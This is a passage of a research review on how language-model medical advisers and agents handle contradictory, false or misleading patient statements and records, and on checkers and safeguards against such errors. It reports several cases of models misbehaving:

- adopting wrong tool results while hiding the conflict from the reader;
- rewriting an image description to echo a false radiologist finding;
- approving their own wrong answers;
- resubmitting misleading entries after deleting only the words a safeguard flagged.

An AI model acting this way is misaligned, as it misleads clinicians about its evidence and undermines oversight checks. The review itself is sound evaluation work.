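A false statement should be easiest to expose when the same person has just contradicted it. To test whether language models detect such contradictions, Li and colleagues built CPB-Bench from their 692 dialogues. They cut each dialogue off just after the patient's difficult statement and had eleven models write the doctor's next reply. A reply failed if it relied on contradictory information without resolving the conflict, accepted a false medical claim, adopted the patient's diagnosis without checking it, or gave way when the patient refused care. GPT-4o flagged suspect replies, and human reviewers made the final decision.

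| What the patient did | Replies from all models | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted themselves | 1,001 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Stated something false as fact | 715 | 25 | 3.5% |
| Diagnosed themselves | 3,025 | 40 | 1.3% |
| Resisted care | 2,871 | 24 | 0.8% |

These rates come from the published counts of failures and dialogues. They may be too low, because the reviewers saw only the replies that GPT-4o had flagged. Even so, the models handled most of these statements acceptably without special instructions. GPT-5 failed twice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times and the small Llama-3.1-8B 68 times.

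Contradictions caused more than half of the 189 failures, although they appeared in only 13% of the dialogues. The dialogues contained everything the models needed to spot them, but the models often picked one version and carried on. A separate test with contradictions written into conversations about babies suggests that the order matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the contradiction 5 times when the parent first said the baby was well and then reported a problem, but 19 times when the reassurance came second, and accepting reassurance too easily is the more dangerous mistake.

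When Li and colleagues continued each of the 189 failed conversations with a simulated patient, the model corrected its mistake in only 4. The simulated patient may have given the model little reason to return to the subject, so better questions from the patient might have helped, but an adviser can't count on patients to notice its errors.

Medical knowledge can also expose a false statement. In another test, the researchers inserted 50 abnormal measurements into real dialogues, such as a blood sugar of 800 that the patient described as under control. GPT-4 did not question the patient's account in 31 cases, compared with 9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4 missed all five measurements that were clinically impossible, while the two newer models caught them all. Models have become better at catching statements that conflict with basic medical knowledge, but this does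 not help with an invented stiff neck, which is medically plausible.

### The price of making a model more suspicious

Li and colleagues then tried four ways of prompting the models to do better:

- Reason step by step before replying.
- Follow sound clinical reasoning and avoid the four failures, which the prompt described.
- Assess the patient's statement for risks before replying.
- Draft a reply, review it for mistakes, and then write the final version.

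They also ran each prompt on 352 ordinary dialogues in which the patient had said nothing problematic, and counted how often the model corrected the patient anyway. Each cell below lists failures in the 692 difficult dialogues first, then needless corrections in the ordinary ones.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 30 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 14 / 0 | 19 / 2 |
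| Step by step | 40 / 7 | 5 / 3 | 18 / 4 | 15 / 4 |
| Avoid the four failures | 1 / 45 | 1 / 6 | 5 / 23 | 3 / 25 |
| Assess the statement first | 8 / 22 | 11 / 8 | 8 / 17 | 6 / 15 |
| Draft and review | 28 / 10 | 6 / 2 | 13 / 11 | 11 / 22 |

GPT-4o made all of these judgements without human review. In a check, it matched human labels about 78% of the time, so small differences mean little, and the starting figures differ from the human-verified ones.

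The explicit instruction nearly eliminated GPT-4's failures but raised its needless corrections from 3 to 45. The trade-off would look worse in practice, where ordinary statements are much more common than in the benchmark. If one patient statement in ten were difficult, then over 1,000 statements the instruction would prevent about 4 of GPT-4's failures and add about 107 needless corrections, or roughly 26 for each failure prevented. The same calculation gives about 45 needless corrections per failure prevented for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 had so few failures without the prompts that none of the four could help it much, and three made it slightly worse.

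A designer might still accept 26 needless corrections to avoid ignoring one blood sugar reading of 800. But besides taking time, the corrections may discourage patients from sharing information. The survey by Levy and colleagues suggests that patients who expect a lecture tend to say less, so an adviser that keeps correcting people who are telling the truth may end up with less false information but more missing information.

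The instruction also worked partly because it described the failures that the researchers then counted. Li and colleagues doubt that it would work as well in practice, where nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. Reviewing a draft doesn't require that knowledge, but it made little difference to GPT-4 or Claude. It helped Gemini but also led to 20 more needless corrections.

### A second model reads the same conversation

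Asking a different model for the final judgement has worked better, at least for one kind of misleading patient. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated patients who were convinced of a wrong diagnosis. They stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest. They invented nothing, and the facts that pointed to the right answer remained in the conversation.

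Six models from 2024 or earlier each questioned these patients for three rounds and then answered a multiple-choice exam question about the case. The researchers used 1,273 cases and ran them again with neutral patients for comparison. In a second arrangement, the original model held the conversation, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, read the transcript and chose the answer.

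| Model that questioned the patient | Its own accuracy: neutral patient | Its own accuracy: biased patient | o1-mini's accuracy: neutral patient | o1-mini's accuracy: biased patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
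| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |

With a biased patient, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 25% right, no better than guessing among four options. When o1-mini read the same conversations, it got 63.7% right.

Having o1-mini make the decision from another model's conversations undid perhaps half of the damage from patients' bias where the first model was weak, and little or none where it was strong. The accuracy lost to bias fell from 39.0 points to 14.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations, by roughly half for the next three models in the table, and from 7.0 to 5.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For GPT-4o, it rose from 8.5 to 12.4. Zuo and colleagues calculate that o1-mini recovered about 90–140% of the lost accuracy for every model except GPT-4o, but this overstates how well it resisted the bias, because o1-mini was also better at answering exam questions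 without bias.

The best result came from a simpler arrangement in which o1-mini questioned the patients itself. The bias then lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%, compared with 5.5 to 14.8 points when it had to rely on another model's conversation. Zuo and colleagues think that weaker models reinforce the patient's story while taking the history, so the slant ends up in the transcript. If so, part of the correction happens during the questioning, which suggests that questioning can still help after a patient has started to mislead.

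Prompts again helped less. Telling the models to watch for bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. Telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered accuracy in four of the six models. The most reliable prompt told the models to consider all relevant medical aspects, without mentioning bias, and added 2.5 to 5.5 points.

The simulated patients made the second model's job easier by describing their cases in unusual detail, including test findings, and sometimes in textbook language, such as a bulging disc pressing on a spinal nerve. A real patient with a fixed idea would probably leave out some of the facts that contradict it. But the simulated patients also never wavered from their mistaken belief, which Zuo and colleagues say may exaggerate the harm that bias does in ordinary consultations.

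### When the same model looks again

A second look is much less effective when a model checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models questions about medical images, such as what a scan showed or where an abnormality was. They then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct. The models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own rather than another model's.

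One explanation is that seeing the first answer biases the check. To test this, Jin and colleagues had the models solve the problem again without showing them the first answer. This corrected 125 of the 1,503 wrong answers (8.3%). Whatever in the image had misled the model the first time usually misled it again. In 75.7% of cases the model repeated its error or gave an answer compatible with it, and in the other 16.0% it made a different error or reached no clear answer.

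The researchers then tested what makes a check useful. They asked models to judge proposed answers about whether a marked region in an image lay left or right of the middle, or above or below it. The models judged correctly in 57.3% of attempts when given a true measurement needed to answer the question, 48.3% when given no measurement, and 44.3% when given a true but irrelevant one. The irrelevant measurement had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gave no evidence for or against the proposed answer.

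Jin and colleagues built a method on this principle. The model produces a second answer without access to the first, then identifies a visible difference that would separate the two. A fresh copy of the model checks for that difference without access to either answer, and a final step matches its finding to one of them. Across all the models and datasets, the method accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, against 58.9% for the best alternative the researchers tried. The average of its success rates on right and wrong answers was still only 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

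An adviser could question patients in a similar way. It could ask the woman with the headache what happens when she tries to lower her chin to her chest, instead of asking whether her neck is stiff. She would then report what she observes rather than her interpretation, and she might not guess which answer points to meningitis. This could correct an honest mistake, but a determined liar could still deceive the adviser just by saying that it hurts.

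The image experiment is an imperfect guide to consultations, because the models were checking their own mistakes rather than a patient's lies, and current commercial models are far stronger. Still, every image was available in full for the second look, and the models failed to get the right answer from it. Having the truth in the material is therefore not enough if the second reader shares the first one's weakness. In the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, o1-mini probably did better partly because it was a different and mostly stronger model than the ones whose conversations it read.

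### Slanted, inconsistent and coherent stories

The woman with the headache could mislead her adviser if, for example, she is convinced that she has a migraine, talks at length about how light hurts her eyes, and mentions her fever only once. A careful second reader could notice the fever, much as o1-mini picked out facts that the simulated patients had played down.

Or she might contradict herself, saying that she takes no medicines and later complaining about the regular blood tests that check her warfarin dose. CPB-Bench suggests that models usually deal with contradictions, though not reliably, and that a model that misses one at first will seldom go back to it. One more question would probably settle the matter, because she has already mentioned the warfarin.

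If a patient with a real headache invents a fever and a stiff neck and keeps to that story, there is no neglected fact or contradiction for a model to find. A stronger model would receive the same account, which would give the same good reason to suspect meningitis. It might well be more confident in that diagnosis than a weaker model, because it is better at recognizing how well the symptoms fit together.

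Questioning can expose some false stories even when they are coherent. At the stricter cut-off, symptom validity tests still caught more than half of the students who knew how the tests work. Claude also exposed the meningitis story in case 084 by asking about medicines. A false story survives questioning only if it covers every answer that bears on the diagnosis. Few people know enough medicine to manage that, but an adviser can't tell when it is dealing with one of them.

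The argument for this distinction combines results from experiments on different models, patients and tasks. None of them varied how consistent a patient's false statements were while keeping everything else the same. The scripts in the founding experiment would make that fairly easy. Researchers could give each case two fabricating patients, one who slips into contradiction and one who never does, and have the same model question both.

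## How does checking against independent data work, and how many errors does it stop?

A consistent false story gives an adviser no reason to be suspicious, so architectural verification has to cover every important statement, including the many true ones.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the woman with the headache says that she takes no medicines and that her neck has been stiff since yesterday. A system with access to her health record could deal with this in six steps:

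1. Split what she said into single statements. Here there are two: she takes no medicines, and her neck has been stiff since yesterday.
2. Pick the statements that could change the advice. Both of these could, whereas a remark about her weekend plans could not.
3. Fetch whatever bears on each statement. For the medicines, this is the pharmacy's log. For the neck, it would be an examination since yesterday, and nobody has done one.
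4. Compare the two versions, looking at the value, the date, and whether each one affirms or denies the fact.
5. Classify the result as an agreement, a conflict or a gap. The pharmacy dispensed warfarin last month, so her first statement conflicts with the log. The file contains nothing about her neck this week, so the second is a gap.
6. Act on the result. The software can correct an entry, ask her again, block the advice or pass the case to a person. Here it might hold back the ibuprofen, ask whether she still takes the warfarin, and send her to someone who can examine her neck.

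Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, used fixed rules to automate the splitting, fetching and comparing. Their software checks a language model's summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record. It turns each sentence into statements with four parts: a subject such as a drug, an attribute such as its dose, a value and a time. For example, it can check a statement that the metoprolol dose was 50 mg daily at discharge, but not the drug's name alone.

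The software then pairs each statement with the record entry closest in meaning, so that "heart attack" can match "myocardial infarction". Because a close match does not count as proof, the software then runs a series of checks to determine whether the two fit.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Number | The summary gives a creatinine level of 1.2, and the record gives 2.1 for the same time |
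| Negation | The summary reports no evidence of pneumonia, and the record shows treatment for pneumonia |
| Time | The summary has a fever ending before discharge, and the record has it lasting until discharge |
| Exclusion | The patient is on a breathing tube and breathing unaided at the same moment |
| Implication | The summary mentions pneumonia but no antibiotics |
| Omission | The record shows three days of antibiotics that the summary leaves out |

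On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the software had a precision of 0.89 (89% of its findings were right) and a recall of 0.82 (it found 82% of what it should have found).

Patients' statements would be harder to check this way. The number check requires an exact match, but people round their blood pressure and say "last week" when they mean ten days ago. The software also has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so a statement that contradicts the record gets the same label as one that the record never mentions. This makes sense for a summary, which should contain only what is in the record, but patients often report things that are not in the record yet. If a patient says she developed a stiff neck yesterday, the record would not mention it whether or not it is true, so the missing entry has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not count against her.

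### Keeping the patient's account apart from the record

*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Verily Health that does separate conflicts from gaps. It is designed for a chatbot that talks to the same patient for months about exercise and daily habits. Most chatbots with a long-term memory replace an old fact when the user says something new. If a patient said they had stopped taking a blood pressure drug, such a chatbot would delete the drug from its notes without alerting a clinician.

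The Verily design keeps two stores, which Pugh and colleagues call a dual-stream memory. One holds what the patient has said, and a language model updates it after each message. The other holds a summary of the health record, which the chatbot can read but not change. Whenever the first store changes, a language model compares the new note with the record and classifies the result as agreement, contradiction, gap or no clinical relevance. For a contradiction or a gap, it also rates the severity, indicates whether the patient may be in immediate danger, and cites the record entries it relied on.

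The model must also account for the age of each entry. It is instructed to rely less on a two-year-old list of medicines, but to keep relying on a recorded allergy however old it is.

To test the design, Pugh and colleagues took 432 real text-message sessions between 26 patients and human coaches. They added 243 artificial sessions in which the patient said something that did not match the health record, such as that they were taking half the prescribed dose. The health records were also artificial. They first gave the comparison step a correct written version of what each patient had said. They then ran the whole system, with the comparison step working from the notes the model had taken.

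| Model | What the comparison step worked from | Mismatches detected | Safety-critical mismatches detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct notes | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | Its own notes | 70.8% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Correct notes | 73.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 56.4% | 66.3% |

The system lost about 14 points with GPT-4o before any comparison took place, because the notes left out details. In one kind of failure, the model summarised a remark about a medicine as a general note on lifestyle and dropped the drug's name. Writing the notes, the first step of the procedure, was therefore a major source of missed mismatches. The notes also captured a smaller share of what patients had said in longer conversations, although the detection rate did not clearly decline.

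The newer GPT-5.4 detected fewer mismatches because it more often classed a statement as agreeing with the record or as irrelevant. Its notes were slightly more faithful to the conversation and much less repetitive, so a designer who switched to it for better notes would have weakened the check.

These detection rates do not measure how well the system catches false statements. Of the 205 mismatches that GPT-4o detected from correct notes, it classed only 29 as contradictions and the other 176 as gaps. In many scenarios the patient's account was the correct one, for example about a medicine that no doctor had entered in the record. The system detected that two accounts differed, but somebody still had to find out which was right. Pugh and colleagues did not test what the chatbot should do after it flags a mismatch.

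The results on false alarms are more encouraging. In the 432 real sessions, which had no planted mismatches, the system reported no contradictions. It classed 16.6% of its results there as gaps, and a manual review found that these were genuinely new clinical information.

### Finding the right entry in a large record

The Verily system worked from a record summary of roughly 1,100 to 1,600 tokens, or about two pages. Real hospital records are far larger and harder to search. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models handle such records in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*. They built a benchmark, EHR-ReasonCon, from 105 notes by doctors and nurses in MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Trained annotators marked 8,042 items in the notes and checked each against 14 tables of measurements, prescriptions and procedures from the same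 hospital stay.

Matching words is often not enough to check a note against the tables. A note may read "no rash", while the nearest table entry records the skin as intact. Other notes describe a trend over several days or a sequence of events, which no single entry can confirm.

Kwon and colleagues also built a system that splits each note into sections, picks out the items to check, and gives the model tools for searching the tables. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it correctly handled 73–80% of the annotated items, depending on the type of note, and about 72% of the items it chose to check. These figures come from the more lenient of two scoring methods, which accepted any clinically reasonable match. An earlier system using the same model correctly handled 28–49% of the annotated items. With the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, the new system correctly handled only 28–30%.

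The models' most common mistake was to stop searching before they had enough evidence, and many of them make the same mistake when they question patients. Another part of the system discarded items about the patient's past or future plans, because the tables covered only the current stay. When Kwon and colleagues removed this filter, the share of checked items that the system got right fell from 72% to 63%. A checker that looked only at this month's data would have the same trouble with a patient who mentions an operation from ten years ago.

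All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search more thoroughly, but better models will not change the annotators' results. The annotators found that 2,195 of the 8,042 items, or 27%, did not match the tables, although hospital staff had written both the notes and the tables and no patient was trying to mislead anyone. In discharge summaries the share was 42%. A mismatch on its own is therefore weak evidence that a patient has said something false.

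### The radiology study

The studies so far measured whether software detects a mismatch, whereas *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors a check prevents. Working mainly at the Charité hospital in Berlin, the researchers built a simulated radiology information system. Six AI agents used it to record whether anyone had passed on an important finding, prepare notes for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), or update the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

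The study used 48 base scenarios, all with invented patients. For 43 of them, the researchers made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the left when the department's own report put it on the right. Another letter repeated a patient's claim that a scan done elsewhere had been normal, with no report to back it up. None of these documents contained instructions aimed at the agent, so the study did not test hacking.

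Each agent worked through all 91 versions three times, with a different level of safeguard each time, making 1,638 episodes:

- With permissions only, the system checked basic matters, such as whether the agent was allowed to write to the file.
- With rules, it also applied 11 fixed tests before saving anything. They checked, for instance, that a cited document existed, was the current version and belonged to the right patient and examination, and that an event the agent reported had an entry in the system.
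- With rules and a checker, a second language model, Gemma-4-31B, also read each proposed entry alongside all the documents the agent could see. It looked for overstated certainty, wrong dates, contradictions and important omissions.

When a safeguard blocked an entry, the agent received a reason and could revise the entry up to twice. Three radiologists had agreed in advance on what counted as a correct result for every version. A program without a language model then scored what the agents had saved. A serious error was one that could have immediate consequences for the patient, such as recording the wrong side or wrongly ruling out a disease.

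| Safeguards | Serious error, all episodes | Serious error, no misleading document | Serious error, misleading document | Task done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 14.9% | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| Rules | 16.7% | 11.5% | 21.6% | 63.4% |
| Rules and checker | 13.2% | 8.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% |

The two safeguards together prevented about a third of the serious errors, and the agents completed at least as many tasks correctly as before. The evidence for the rules alone is weaker. Their estimated effect was a drop of 2.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so they may have made no difference. These averages across six agents came from an exploratory analysis. Eminovic and colleagues had planned to analyse each agent separately, but 48 scenarios were too few to show a clear effect of either safeguard in any single agent.

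The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a serious error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Claude without the extra safeguards did better than the average agent with both. Claude may have had a small advantage because the researchers used another Claude model to help draft the scenarios.

### Did the safeguards stop the errors that false information caused?

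The table also shows how much a misleading document raised the rate of serious errors, a comparison that Eminovic and colleagues do not make. With permissions only, serious errors were 10.1 percentage points more common when there was a misleading document (25.0% against 14.9%). The gap was still 10.1 points with rules, and 9.1 with rules and the checker. The safeguards lowered the error rate by similar amounts with and without a misleading document, so most of the errors they prevented seem to have been ones that agents also made when every document was correct. The margins of error are wide, and five scenarios had no misleading version, so the safeguards may have reduced the extra harm from the misleading document somewhat more or less than the figures suggest.

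The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that ended in a serious error and in 83% of those that did not. Of their seriously wrong statements, 58% cited the document, including all 14 of Claude's. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the agents misjudged the information rather than simply missing it. MiniMax M3 was an exception, since it often made its errors without opening the document.

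The rules were good at catching information copied from the wrong examination, as one successful block shows. A CT scan had unexpectedly shown a blood clot in a patient's lung, and no one had told the referring doctor. The file also held an X-ray report from the day before, with a note that its finding, fluid around the lung, had been passed on by telephone. GLM-5.3 copied that finding into the CT summary, along with its status as already passed on, which suggested that the doctor knew the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination. The agent removed the statement and asked for someone to tell the doctor about the clot.

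The rule worked because the false impression came from a document in the wrong place. An agent can still pass every test of that kind by citing an outside letter that is up to date and concerns the right patient and examination but names the wrong side. The checker could compare the letter with the department's own report, but it then had to choose which to rely on. When no second document existed, it had nothing to compare the letter with.

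The study therefore mainly tested whether statements had a proper source, the right status and support elsewhere in the stored documents. The file sometimes held good independent evidence, such as the department's report on the collapsed lung. But neither the agents nor the checker could order a new scan or examine anyone. When the file could not settle a question, the best available action was to ask a person for clarification.

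### Most blocks were unnecessary

With rules alone, 71 of 196 blocks (36%) stopped a wrong entry, compared with 191 of 595 (32%) with rules and the checker. Half of the unnecessary blocks under rules alone came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a task's status if the designers had not written a test for it.

Across the 546 episodes with both safeguards, the drop of 6.2 points means about 34 fewer episodes with a serious error. There were 404 unnecessary blocks, or roughly 12 for each such episode avoided. This trade-off is better than it sounds, because the agent normally rewrote the entry itself within seconds, and some of the other blocks prevented less serious errors. It would be much worse if a doctor had to review every block. Unnecessary blocks can also stop useful work. In the collapsed lung case, the safeguards blocked MiniMax's summary four times, each time without good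 reason, and the agent never saved it.

Of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, 41 (24%) still ended in a serious error. In some of these, the agent deleted only the words that the safeguard had flagged and resubmitted the misleading content.

Eminovic and colleagues tested a better checker by replacing Gemma with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. Claude blocked about half as many entries (135 against 240), but only 28% of its blocks were justified, compared with 32% for Gemma. Serious errors were 2.1 points more common with Claude, a difference well within the margin of error. This was a single run with two agents, so it can't rule out a modest benefit, but it fits the argument that a more capable reader gains little when the misleading material looks well supported and there is nothing new to compare it with.

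### Having the evidence is not the same as using it

A smaller experiment gave models the scan itself, which the radiology agents lacked. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), four Claude models each answered yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images. The researchers then told each model that a radiologist had found the opposite of the truth and asked again. They counted only the questions that the model had first answered correctly.

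The models gave up their correct answer in 77–89% of these cases. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, did so in 10 of 13 cases when the false finding came from a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when the same finding came from a software tool. Roy and colleagues warn that the findings also differed in how they were delivered, since the radiologist's arrived as ordinary text and the tool's as data that the model had to request.

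Deferring to a radiologist is reasonable, since Opus 5 alone had answered only 72% of the questions correctly and a real radiologist would probably do better. The more serious problem is how the models explained their new answers. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally domed diaphragm and no sign of overinflated lungs. After reading the false finding, it reported overinflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its dome, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A doctor reading this would think that the image and the radiologist independently supported the same conclusion, but the model's new description of the image had come from the false finding.

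People can be influenced in the same way. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some of which came with a wrong suggestion from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

A designer could keep the image as an independent check by having the model read it before receiving anyone else's account, then having separate software compare the reading with that account. Similarly, the model could read a laboratory result before receiving the patient's claim. The experiment used 20 images and models from one company, so its exact percentages mean little, but a drop from 13 correct answers to 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

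### The missing experiment

None of these studies let a model check a patient's invented symptoms against an examination or a blood test. No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors such a check prevents, so the remedy that Luo and colleagues proposed in April 2026 has not been tested directly. They left examinations and tests out of their own experiment. They also dropped 22 of the original 107 cases, the ones where an examination or scan would have mattered most, because no model could diagnose them from conversation alone.

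Several simulated clinics have most of the necessary parts. *AgentClinic* can supply test results, and *Adaptive Reasoning and Acting in Medical Language Agents* (2024) describes how researchers can also give its patients biases. But when Schmidgall and colleagues compared patients with different biases, all of them had the same symptoms, so the biases did not add invented symptoms. In *ClinDEF* (2025), the instructions for the simulated patient and for the test reports start from the same disease, and the reports must fit it.

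Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, came close in another way. Their benchmark lets a model question a patient and search a health record within the same task, as verification requires. However, they wrote the patient's answers from the same hospital files as the record, so the model has to combine the two sources but never has to choose between an invented symptom and a record that contradicts it.

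One reason for the gap is that researchers usually make simulated patients cooperative and truthful, as *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* (2026) points out. Psychiatrists and psychologists have studied exaggeration and concealment for decades, but the benchmarks reflect little of that work.

*DynamicDx* is still the closest thing to a direct evaluation of independent checking. Altered histories lowered accuracy in that study even though the models could order tests. But the researchers did not run the same altered cases without tests, so we cannot tell how many errors the tests prevented.

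A proper experiment would use the same fabricating patients under three conditions: no tests, tests that the model can request, and a fixed set of checks that the software always runs. The second and third conditions could give very different results, because a false history can also mislead a model about which tests to request, as it did with the man who had Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease. The experiment would also need honest patients, to count how often a check wrongly overruled them.

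## What if the outside source is wrong, or there is none?

A check can overrule an honest patient when the record is wrong. Suppose the woman with the headache stopped taking warfarin last year, but her clinic still lists it. She truthfully says that she takes no medicines, the software reports a conflict, and she has to answer another question. A missing entry is more dangerous. If she does take warfarin but collects it from a pharmacy outside the system, the empty log seems to confirm her false denial, and the adviser suggests ibuprofen more confidently than it would have without the check.

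### Wrong data can be worse than no data

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a faulty tool does worse than one with no working tool at all. Their agents answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. The instructions and the eight-step limit stayed the same, and only the search results changed. A search returned the correct material, material from the wrong pages, or nothing useful, in which case the agent had to rely on what the model had learned in training. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

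| Model | No information | Correct results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 42.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |

GPT-4o scored 52.7 without any search results, but almost nothing with wrong ones. Part of that drop may be harmless, because an agent also gets no points for declining to answer, which is a sensible response to irrelevant pages. Qwen2.5-7B's drop in a small calculator test is harder to excuse. It solved 83% of school mathematics problems with a working calculator, 52% without its help, and 14% when the calculator's results were off by about a tenth.

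The damage was much smaller when the agent later got correct information. When only the first search returned incorrect results, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it scored with correct results throughout. One bad entry in a record may therefore do little harm if the adviser keeps looking and a better source exists.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two simple fixes. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable helped only slightly. Repeating each query, and accepting a result only if the repeats agreed, helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat but made Llama worse. When most results were wrong, this filter rejected nearly all of them for Qwen2.5-7B, but the final answers improved little because the agent had to rely on its own limited knowledge. A medical adviser has even less to fall back on, because it has no prior knowledge of the particular patient and, if it rejects the record,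 has only the statement it was trying to check.

Those models date from 2024. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 14 mostly newer models. They rewrote search results to include a believable wrong answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. The models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time. Trusting a search engine about recent events is often reasonable, so a fairer measure counts only questions that a model had answered correctly without searching. The models still switched to the wrong answer on 56.4% of those. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did better on a smaller set of questions, but still gave up a correct answer in 33–40% of cases.

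Yang and colleagues gave the models a calculation tool and altered its output. When two Qwen models adopted the wrong number, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of cases and usually contained the correct number. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a wrong result included a warning. A doctor who saw only the final advice would seldom know about the conflict.

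Roy and colleagues found similar evidence with medical images. All four Claude models they tested were less accurate when a software tool reported false findings than when they had no tool. The drop ranged from 75.0 points in the weakest model to 5.6 in the strongest, and was statistically significant only in the two weakest. Stronger models may be better protected, but the test used only 20 images, which is too few to show by how much.

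### When a source looks more reliable than it is

A language model may also trust a source because of how it looks. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes an experiment that Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. The researchers added one invented recommendation to each of several real hospital discharge notes, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed gullet. They also collected health myths from Reddit and asked language models to identify false medical information in both.

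Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit posts. Dennstädt says there were 20 models, while Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine.

That gap overstates the effect of clinical language, because the two sets contained different claims. A popular myth is easier to recognise than new and fairly mild bad advice, since articles debunking the myth were probably in the model's training data. The same study included invented clinical scenarios that doctors had checked. The trade-press summary *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that models seldom accepted the false claims in these scenarios, so a medical setting can't be the whole explanation.

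Better evidence comes from the part of the study that kept the claim the same and changed the argument for it. The models were more likely to accept the claim when a sentence was added saying that a senior clinician had confirmed it, but acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the added sentence said that many people supported it, although neither sentence contained any medical evidence. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements overall and some much smaller models accepted over 60%, so newer models may well do better.

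Yang and colleagues found a sharper contrast in arithmetic. Six models adopted a wrong result 40.2% of the time when it came from their calculation tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied it. The models seem to have checked the user's arithmetic and trusted the tool's, although the two set-ups also differed in which tools the models could use. With search results, it made almost no difference whether the tool or the user supplied them, perhaps because a model can't work out a fact such as who is chancellor the way it can redo a sum.

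Labelling doubtful information did not work as a remedy in a small experiment with Claude Opus 5. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked the model for an item's colour code and let it abstain if it had no good basis for an answer. When the only basis was an unsupported remark in an earlier assistant message, the model never used the code. When the same claim came back as a stored record, the model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later.

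In another version, the record carried the label "unchecked" and several cautions. The model used 15 of 24 wrong codes but only 3 of 12 correct ones, down from 11 of 12 without the label. The warnings therefore seem to have discouraged it from using correct codes more than from using wrong ones.

When the instructions told the model to inspect both a stored record and a piece of ordinary text, it followed either one almost every time, so the stored format was not essential. Bronder also points out that the model had no evidence against the false codes, so using them may have been the best way to complete an artificial task.

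### When the record repeats the patient

Bronder's experiment began with a worry about AI systems that keep notes. For example, an agent might guess that a customer has a certain subscription and save the guess. When another session retrieves the note days later, it looks like a fact from a database. A patient's remark in a health record, such as the woman's statement that she takes no medicines, can also come to look like an established fact.

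In the earlier worked example, an illness affected 10% of patients and an honest "yes" had a likelihood ratio of 8. An independent source of the same quality multiplies the likelihood ratio by eight again, but a copy of the patient's answer multiplies it by only one, because the copy would say yes whether or not the patient is ill:

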